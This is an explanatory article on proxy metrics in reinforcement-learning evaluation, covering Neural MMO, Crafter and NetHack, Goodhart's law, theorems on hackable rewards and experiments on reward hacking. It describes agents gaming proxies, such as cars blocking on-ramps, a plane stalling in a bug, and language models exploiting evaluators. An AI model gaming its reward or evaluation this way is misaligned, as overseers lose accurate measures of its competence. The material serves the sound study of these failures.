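# Proxy metrics in agent evaluation: what survival time, achievement scores, exploration distance and skill ratings can miss

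## What survival, achievement, exploration and skill metrics measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical feedback. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, many of which are games. They usually want to know something broad, such as whether the agent plays well, but they can only record narrower things, such as how long it survived, how many milestones it passed, how far it walked, what level its character reached and which opponents it beat. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the competence they want to assess.

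*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small foraging game played on a grid, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls between. At each time step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. It can eat only where the food is, and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, and it is hungry again on any step after one in which it did not eat.

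The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose actions. A good policy here is to go to the water when thirsty and otherwise to go to the food and eat. An episode is one run of the environment, which ends when the agent dies or reaches the time limit, 200 steps in this game. After each step the agent receives a number called a reward, and its return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. If the reward is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, an agent that goes 120 steps without hunger has a return of 120. During training, many algorithms use a discounted version of this sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

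### Target, reward and metric

The target behaviour, the reward and the metric are easy to confuse. The target behaviour is the competence the evaluator cares about, here staying fed. The reward is the signal the training algorithm is designed to increase. The metric is the number the evaluator reports afterwards.

In the foraging game, the metric counts steps without hunger, which matches the target exactly. The reward need not match either of them. Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so designers often add rewards for useful intermediate states, such as having drunk. If being hungry but not thirsty is rewarded at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking, as Booth and colleagues note. An agent that learns this policy perfectly gets a high return but stays hungry.

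*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that different performance metrics typically rank the same policies differently, so even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. In larger games, the target, the reward and the metric often differ, and the results may not include the target at all.

### Three games

Neural MMO imitates massively multiplayer online games. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a tile world in which up to 1,024 agents look for food and water, fight each other and computer-controlled characters, and gain skills and armour. Food is limited, water pools are few but never run dry, and an agent that runs out of food or water starts to lose health.

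*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional, single-player game similar to Minecraft, designed to test many abilities in one environment. The agent sees only images of its surroundings and must eat, drink, sleep, fend off monsters and build tools in a new world each episode. Hafner defined 22 achievements, from collecting basic resources to mining a diamond.

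NetHack is a famously difficult dungeon game from 1987. The player descends through more than fifty partly random levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then has to escape and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the unmodified game to reinforcement-learning software.

| Game | Target behaviour | Training reward | Reported metric |
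|---|---|---|---|
| Neural MMO | Broad competence in a crowded world | By default, −1 for dying and 0 otherwise | Lifetime, achievement score, kills, equipment, exploration distance, foraging level |
| Crafter | A wide range of abilities | +1 for each achievement on its first unlocking in an episode; ±0.1 per health point gained or lost | Success rate on each achievement, and a composite score |
| NetHack (score task) | Ascending | In-game score | Average in-game score over 1,000 unseen episodes |

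Crafter deliberately separates the reward used to train agents from the score used to evaluate them. The composite score combines the 22 success rates into one number, giving extra weight to achievements an agent rarely manages. Hafner acknowledges that agents trained on the reward are "evaluated by something they only indirectly optimize for", and that this can change their ranking.

Küttler and colleagues thought in 2020 that winning NetHack ("ascending") was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, they recommended the in-game score as a "sensible proxy" for incremental progress. The score reflects dungeon depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items, among other things, but they warned that expert players can win while keeping their score low.

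### Five kinds of metric

Lifetime is the number of time steps an agent survives in an episode. It is easy to record from the first episode, and it separates very weak agents from slightly better ones long before any of them performs well. But an agent can raise it by hiding. Hafner observes that in earlier environments a player could often survive by doing nothing, whereas in Crafter it constantly faces hunger, thirst, fatigue and zombies. An idle agent in Neural MMO starves too, but one that settles between a pool and a patch of forest and runs from all other agents may live a long time with very little skill. Suarez and colleagues also warn that when a whole population learns to fight, average survival may fall even though every agent has become more capable, because each now has more dangerous neighbours.

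Designers use achievement scores when the final goal is so distant that nearly every agent would score zero on it. An achievement score is based on predefined milestones, and each normally counts only once per episode so that an agent can't farm the same small reward repeatedly. In Neural MMO, an agent might get a few points for its first piece of armour, more for defeating three other players and many for crossing the whole map. Suarez and colleagues argue that a high score "somewhat guarantees complex behavior" because designers choose the milestones for their difficulty. The guarantee is only partial because a milestone records only that something happened. In Crafter, an agent gets credit for making a sword even if it never learns to fight with it.

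Exploration distance measures how far an agent gets from its starting point. Neural MMO adds horizontal and vertical tiles, so an agent 30 tiles east and 12 tiles north of its start scores 42. The metric is attractive because it is graded, it requires no judgement about which places are worth visiting, and an agent that never leaves its starting area will probably miss most of what a large map offers. But an agent can also score high by walking in a straight line until it starves. An agent that searches the area around its start thoroughly and returns to the best pool scores much lower, though it may be the better forager.

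Some games give characters skill levels, which rise as a character repeats an activity. In Neural MMO, foraging earns experience in Hunting and Fishing, and higher levels let the agent gather and carry more. Skill levels are convenient metrics because the game already computes them, they change throughout an episode, and they seem to summarise a history of successful practice. But they also reward mere repetition. Pools never run dry, so an agent can gain levels by returning to the same safe one. Good players also don't always want a high level. Küttler and colleagues mention a known human strategy in NetHack of delaying levelling up, because stronger characters meet stronger monsters.

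A skill rating estimates a player's strength relative to others from match results, and is unrelated to levels inside the game. In the Elo system, used in chess, the expected score of player A against player B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. TrueSkill also handles matches with many players and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. Ratings are useful where there is no absolute measure of performance, and they improve on raw win rates because they account for the strength of the opponents.

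Neural MMO can evaluate a policy in a world with only copies of itself or in a tournament with other policies. Suarez and colleagues recommend the tournament for comparing algorithms because performance against copies reveals little about overall quality. They run several simulations with a mix of submitted agents and scripted bots, rank the policies by average reward, and use the ranking to compute TrueSkill ratings. They scale these ratings so that their scripted combat bot scores 1500 and a 100-point lead means a 95% win rate, so the ratings cannot be compared with chess ratings.

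The skill rating is based on how agents rank by collected reward, so it misses whatever the reward doesn't measure. It also depends on the opponents. The scripted combat bot attacks agents it estimates to be weaker and flees from stronger ones, so a policy that had only learned to exploit this behavior would raise its rating without getting better against other opponents.

### Goodhart's law

A metric with these loopholes can still be useful. Among agents that nobody has optimized for survival, those that live longer may well be the better players. That relationship becomes less reliable when someone optimizes agents for survival in order to make them play better.

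Goodhart's law, the standard name for the problem, comes from monetary policy. *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975) discussed British experience after the central bank changed its methods in 1971. In a later recollection, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explained that central banks wanted to control inflation and targeted whichever measure of the money supply had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts "pressure" on it for purposes of control.

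The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities, she wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people have turned it into a target. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but also more absolute. Goodhart had described a tendency, and he later called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. His version is more useful for benchmarks because it names two things to look for: a statistical relationship between metric and competence, and pressure on that relationship.

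Goodhart's law can apply to game-playing agents even if they do not know they are being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Two of the four forms they distinguish require only selecting cases with high values of the proxy. Other explanations of the law often depend on people knowing that they are being measured. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, for example, attributes the effect to humans changing their behaviour in response to the measure.

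### Pressure from training and pressure from selection

When an agent is trained with the in-game score as its reward, every policy update favours whatever raised the score, including loopholes. Training on a metric is fairly easy to detect, because the reward function is in the code.

People can put the same pressure on a metric by choosing between agents. A researcher might train twenty agents with no reward except a penalty for dying, measure how far each one travels, and publish the one that went furthest. Although no agent was rewarded for distance, the published one is more likely than the others to be an aimless wanderer and to have been lucky in the measured episodes. Fresh test episodes would expose the luck but not the aimlessness, because an aimless wanderer would still travel far.

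Developers can both select and train models to do well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and their measured ratings differed only by normally distributed error, the top rating would on average be about two standard deviations of that error above the variant's true rating. The paper also reports a controlled experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a test set of Arena-like prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, as the paper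 discloses.

In reinforcement learning, selection mostly happens through hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers fix before training. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, showed that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seed used for tuning, and advise testing on different seeds. Selection can also build up across a whole field, even if no single laboratory does much of it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes how researchers implicitly optimise on a shared test set by copying settings and architectures that did well on it. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) suggests, more tentatively, that the settings of two well-known agents, Rainbow and DER, fit their benchmarks' training budgets too closely.

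In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. If a designer keeps adjusting the reward until the reported metric improves, and the agent trains on that reward, the metric influences what the agent learns even though it never appears in the training code. Knowing that an agent wasn't trained on a metric is therefore not enough to tell how strongly it was optimized for that metric.

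### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several ways to check whether a metric still tracks competence, and each establishes something different. Theory gives conditions under which improving a proxy stops improving the goal, but it can't establish whether a particular game meets them. Experiments with a known true goal can locate the point where this happens, usually in small or artificial settings. Recomputing Crafter's composite score from its component success rates shows what the formula itself contributes to the score.

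Tables that report several metrics for the same Neural MMO agents can show that the metrics disagree, but not which one is right. Competitions show how teams try to raise a single metric when their ranking depends on it. Human games of NetHack include wins, so they can be used to check whether score tracks success among players far stronger than the early learning agents. Case reports from people who watched agents play can prove that an exploit exists, but they give little idea of how common it is. Reviews of benchmark practice cover many papers, so they can show how often researchers report enough for a reader to notice a problem.

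## Theory of when improving a proxy stops improving the goal

Consider three policies in a survival game similar to Neural MMO. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Behaviour | Lifetime (steps) | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starver | Wanders off and runs out of food | 150 | 3 |
| Builder | Forages, makes tools and armour, eventually loses a fight | 600 | 12 |
| Hider | Stays beside water with food in reach and flees from everyone | 1,000 | 4 |

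Suppose the evaluator wants broad competence, and milestones measure it well enough to serve as the goal. If a laboratory's agents all behave like the starver or the builder, lifetime is an excellent proxy, because the agents that live longer also reach more milestones. Optimising for lifetime moves the laboratory from the starver's 3 milestones to the builder's 12. If it keeps optimising until it reaches the hider, its agent lives another 400 steps but reaches only 4 milestones. Across all three policies, the linear correlation between lifetime and milestones is only 0.14.

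Most of the theory concerns whether a policy like the hider has to exist, and whether optimising the proxy is likely to lead there.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal G that nobody can observe directly and a metric M that stands in for it. They distinguish four ways that selecting on M, for example by keeping only cases above a threshold, can go wrong.

The regressional form can arise from noise alone. If M = G + error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a large positive error. For example, an agent's average lifetime over ten episodes depends partly on skill and partly on how close to food it happened to start. If skill and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an agent two units above average in measured lifetime is on average only one unit above average in skill. The longest-lived agent still has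 the highest expected skill, but it is probably less skilled than its lifetime suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact metric.

The harm from noise depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + error, and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, then becomes useless and finally harmful as the error's tail grows. Hiding could have a similar effect on lifetime. If a few agents find a spot where they live ten times as long as any builder,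 the top of a lifetime ranking will consist mostly of hiders.

In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among beginner agents in Neural MMO, those with a greater exploration distance have probably survived longer and found food. But the agents with the greatest distances walk in a straight line and leave no time for foraging or building. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such a break can occur because the evaluator fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of cases, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

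The causal form arises when someone intervenes on the metric. Good fighters usually make a sword because they need one, so the sword achievement is a reasonable sign of fighting ability. If a designer adds a large reward for making a sword, agents will make swords whether or not they can fight. Intervening on a shared cause can also weaken a correlation. When food is scarce, good foragers live longer and reach more milestones. If a designer makes food plentiful, everyone eats, so any remaining correlation between lifetime and milestones must come from something else.

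Training can produce the causal form because it can change how an agent comes to make a sword, but choosing among finished agents can't. An achievement may therefore work well for ranking agents that were trained on something else but fail as a training reward.

The adversarial form involves other people or agents with their own goals. For example, tournament organisers want to find the agent that plays best in general, while each team wants to win. A team that trains its agent to exploit the scripted bots raises its skill rating without helping the organisers find the best agent. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

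### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of a proxy and a goal that can come apart. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its expected return under R₂. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

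Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves one return and worsens the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A pair that ties on either return doesn't make them hackable. In the invented example, switching from the builder to the hider raises lifetime from 600 to 1,000 but lowers milestones from 12 to 4, so lifetime and milestones are hackable. If the starver and the builder are the only policies compared, the same two rewards are unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on the policies being compared as well as on the rewards.

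Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy and goal are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the goal.

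A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable. The attic and bedroom together score 2 on the proxy, but they are worth only 2.5, less than the kitchen alone. Crafter's training reward also gives the same amount for every achievement, whether the agent has collected wood or mined a diamond. That reward is hackable if an evaluator values the diamond more than several easy achievements together, and some policies get the easy ones while others get the diamond.

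The proxy that omits only the kitchen is safe for deterministic policies, where the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.9 on both the proxy and the goal. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the goal score.

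Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return from one while lowering the expected return from the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return from it. A nontrivial proxy for a nontrivial goal can therefore be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does.

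The proof uses visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward can therefore be treated as a vector in the space of visit counts, and return rises fastest in that vector's direction. If the proxy and goal vectors, each scaled to length 1, are at an angle θ, a step in the direction of the proxy vector minus the goal vector raises the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the goal return by the same amount. When a policy takes every action with some positive probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its visit counts a little in any direction the game's rules allow, including this one, so the policies before and after the step form a hackable pair.

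The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions but nothing special about how the game works. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives it in a different way, from how return changes with the action probabilities.

### Restricting the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when only policies whose proxy return is within some ε of the best possible are considered. They make this restriction because many stochastic policies are absurd, and no sensible training algorithm would produce them. The result also holds for nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state. The proof requires only a region in which every action probability can vary slightly, and both sets of policies contain one.

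If the set of policies is finite, however, as with all deterministic policies in a finite game, then for any goal there is some non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually rotating the goal's arrow until just before it would reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point, the rotated reward gives the two policies equal returns, and a tie does not make the reward hackable.

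*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-trivial reward ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse, so a harmless tie between just two of them is impossible.

This theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but it doesn't show that lifetime or distance is one. If the goal can be measured, an evaluator with a short list of agents can check whether the metric and the goal rank any pair in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses an even smaller set, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the current proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable on those two. Such results cover only the policies in the set, so they may not hold when a new one is added. For example, lifetime passes the check for the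 starver and the builder but fails it once the hider is included.

### Why the goal can rise first and fall later

A hackable pair is a problem only if training moves from the better policy to the worse one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same geometry to explain how the path of training can make performance on the goal rise and then fall.

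They represent each policy by its discounted visit frequencies, the visit counts described above. In a game with |S| states and |A| actions, each policy becomes a point with |S| × |A| coordinates. The game's rules limit which points are possible. For example, an agent cannot be at the pool without walking there, and more time at the pool means less time elsewhere. The possible points form a convex polytope, which is a many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are deterministic policies, and stochastic policies fill the space between them. With two states and two actions, the polytope is two-dimensional and can be drawn on paper.

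Each reward defines a direction across this polytope. Only the part of that direction that lies within the polytope's own dimensions affects how the reward ranks policies, because policies don't differ in any other direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure how well a proxy matches the goal by the angle between the two rewards' projected directions. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

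They model training as steepest ascent, in which the policy always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. From a point inside the polytope, the policy moves straight along the proxy's arrow, so the goal return also rises if the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90°.

Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can't continue in the same direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and the goal may decrease as it does.

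An invented example on a flat map shows how improving a proxy can start to lower the goal. The proxy points north and the goal points north-west, 45° away. Each unit the policy moves north raises proxy return by 1 and goal return by about 0.71. The policy then meets a wall that runs 20° north of due east, and it can only get further north by sliding east along the wall. Each unit of sliding raises proxy return by about 0.34 but lowers goal return by about 0.42. If the goal had pointed north-east, also 45° from the proxy, each unit of sliding would have raised goal return by about 0.91.

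The goal can fall only if the angle between proxy and goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In this example, those angles are 45° and 20°. A smaller angle between proxy and goal therefore makes a fall less likely. More optimisation makes a fall more likely, because the policy meets more walls and each one turns its path further from the proxy's original direction.

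In a survival game, the walls are limits such as the number of steps in an episode. An agent early in training wastes many steps, so it can learn to eat more often and build more at the same time. Once it wastes none, it can become safer only by giving up something else, such as a trip to look for iron. Whether this makes it less competent depends on what it would otherwise have done with those steps.

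### How often the goal fell in random environments

To see how common this pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments in which they knew both the goal reward and the proxy reward. These included square grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff the agent could slip over, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. They varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the goal, and blended it with increasing proportions of the other to make proxies at increasing angles from the goal.

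They then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation, from nearly random to optimal for the proxy. They scaled returns so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The normalised drop height is the highest goal return at any level of optimisation minus the goal return at full optimisation. If the goal return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2. In the invented survival game, if the worst and best possible results were 3 and 12 milestones, going from the builder to the hider would be a drop of 0.89.

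The goal dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, and small drops were much more common than large ones. This percentage doesn't include every poor proxy, because the drop was zero if optimisation raised the goal slightly and then left it there, far below what was possible.

In follow-up experiments, drops tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the goal was larger, as the geometry suggests, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The goal also tended to peak earlier when the angle was larger. Agents that gave less weight to future rewards had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference, which Karwowski and colleagues take as a reason to expect the problem in larger environments too.

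They also derived a rule for stopping training before any drop in the goal. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's projected arrow. In the map example, with θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71. The gain falls from 1 to 0.34 at the wall, so training stops there.

The rule prevented the drop in every case but often gave up a lot of goal return. It stops whenever any goal within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual goal would have kept rising, as with the north-east goal on the map. The average loss depended strongly on the environment.

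| Environment | Average goal return lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two ways of applying optimisation pressure, which gave similar results. Using the method in practice also requires estimating θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the estimate. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

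### Correlation under a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues' definition is so strict that almost every practical proxy fails it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. They imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a quantity that tracks the goal within it. Its definition therefore includes a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

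In their main example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are clearly correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

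Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, language-model training on human preferences, and a small tomato-watering game. In each, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy, but optimising the proxy removed the correlation and reduced the true return below its starting level. Several of these settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits familiar cases but do not measure how common reward hacking is.

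Whether a policy counts as hacking the proxy also depends on the base policy. Suppose lifetime is a correlated proxy in the invented game and training on it produces the hider, which reaches 4 milestones. The hider has hacked the proxy if the base policy is the builder, which reaches 12, but not if it is the starver, which reaches 3.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much a new policy π must improve the true return over the base policy π₀:

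true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. Each pair has a ratio, its frequency under π divided by its frequency under π₀, and χ² is the average of this ratio over π's visits, minus 1.

If r = 0.9 and the proxy has improved by two standard deviations, the formula guarantees a true improvement as long as χ² is below about 21. At r = 0.5, the limit is about 5.3. If π spends any time in a situation that π₀ never reaches, χ² is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee, however high r is.

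This suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty works better when it is based on how the situations reached by the trained policy differ from those reached by the base policy, rather than only on how their choices differ in each situation. In the insulin simulator, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with their best penalty in that simulator raised the true return from −72,600 under the base policy to −47,600, whereas training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000.

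*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this method optimises one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. The paper instead trains against the worst proxy with that correlation, and reports consistently better worst-case returns.

### From today's agents to stronger ones

A benchmark correlation usually compares different agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare moments in the play of one policy. Neither approach can account for behaviour that no agent has yet produced. Even the rank correlation of 0.91 between lifespan and tasks completed, found in competition results, describes only the agents compared. A stronger agent may find a hiding place that none of them could reach or hold, and the correlation would then be a poor guide to that agent, even though it remained correct for the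 others.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than a policy that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with only a little information about the goal can still help. Such a proxy could therefore work in every test on weak agents and still fail when a more capable agent maximises it.

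To check whether a proxy still correlates with the goal, an evaluator has to measure the goal again on stronger agents, especially those with unusually high proxy scores. In the invented game, counting the hider's milestones would be enough. Adding more starvers and builders to the sample would only make the old correlation look more certain.

### What the theorems leave open about real benchmarks

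None of these theorems gives the probability that a real benchmark ranks its agents wrongly. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and no training run would ever produce either policy. The definition also treats the proxy and the goal symmetrically, although a policy with a high goal return and a low proxy return is usually less worrying, because optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the related problem of planning with an inaccurate model of the environment, and proposes a version of its own definition that ignores reversals below a chosen size. Under this relaxed definition, the paper can guarantee safety for sufficiently short planning horizons.

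Karwowski and colleagues measured the 19.3% on their mixture of small environments and random rewards, and a different mixture would give a different percentage. Benchmark designers choose their metrics deliberately, which may make those metrics better than random proxies, but agents in large games can find strategies that the designers never considered. Karwowski and colleagues also computed their policies with a planning algorithm that had full knowledge of the environment. Agents in Crafter or NetHack learn from limited experience and may stop improving long before further gains on the proxy start to harm the goal.

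The impossibility theorem applies to expected returns, so it does not cover every game metric. It covers lifetime, which is the return from a reward of 1 for every step alive, and the total number of achievements if the state records which ones the agent has already unlocked. It does not cover Crafter's composite score, which is a formula applied to success rates over many episodes, or skill ratings, which depend on who else is playing. Either metric can still rank two agents in the opposite order from the goal, but the theorem does not prove that it must. Estimating how often such reversals happen takes experiments in which researchers know the true goal and can measure it as the proxy improves.

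## Experiments in which the true goal is known

Testing whether training on a proxy harms the goal requires measuring the goal, which is simplest when the goal fits in a few lines of code. The experimenter writes one reward function for the goal and a deliberately flawed one for the proxy, trains agents on the proxy alone, and then computes both returns for every agent. Karwowski and colleagues did something similar with a planning algorithm in small random environments, but the experiments below use agents that learn from experience or from recorded data.

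This design can give causal evidence. Suppose two groups of agents differ only in the size of their neural networks, and the agents with larger networks get a higher proxy return but a lower goal return. Unless the results are due to chance variation between runs, network size must have caused both differences. Published agents usually differ in many ways, so a correlation between their metrics can't establish what caused it.

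The drawback of these experiments is that their goals are artificial. If a program can compute the goal at every step, the experimenter could have trained on it directly and is always using a flawed proxy on purpose. The experiments can show how a mismatch between proxy and goal grows during training, but not how large it is for lifetime in Neural MMO or score in NetHack.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that researchers who look only for a rising proxy and a falling goal will miss some exploits. An exploit can be present from the start, or it can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. The paper also advises researchers to report the proxy and goal scores along with the gap between them, because the gap depends on the proxy's units.

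### Nine faulty proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four environments. Three are the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

The proxies went wrong in three ways. Some included the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others used a similar quantity in place of the right one, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured the right quantity over too small an area, counting speed only near where the ramp joins the highway.

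Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable while keeping the proxy the same. They used larger networks, trained for longer, and reduced the noise in what the agents observed. They also made actions finer, so that a car could choose its acceleration more precisely.

With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the goal. In four of those cases the goal return fell suddenly, because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour once they passed some level of capability. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the other cars, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp.

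An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 continue at 25, and the average over all 21 cars is 23.8. The average is almost a fifth higher when the car stays on the ramp, but its driver never reaches their destination.

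One of the four proxies that continued to track the true goal was a survival metric. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised their scores because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. The one exception was that some agents found a bug that stalled the plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without playing because it met no enemies.

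Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the goal were positively correlated in most cases. Since five of the nine proxies failed, at least one must have failed despite a positive correlation. An evaluator who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the sudden falls, because both returns looked good until the behaviour changed.

*SimHack* (2026) offers more hope of advance warning. The method learns from reference training runs how reward hacking develops, then predicts when hacking will start in a new run. Its predictions tracked the shifts in onset when the researchers changed the model size, learning rate, number of attempts per prompt or order of the prompts. However, they changed only one of these at a time, and they describe the method as a way to compare the risk of different training recipes rather than an exact simulation.

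### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues concluded that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, mostly with language models, have had mixed results.

Some of these experiments support the claim that larger models exploit proxy rewards more often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the reward in 8% of cases after training, while base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in 45–50%. Exploitation appeared only in models that had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. This looks like the kind of threshold Pan and colleagues found.

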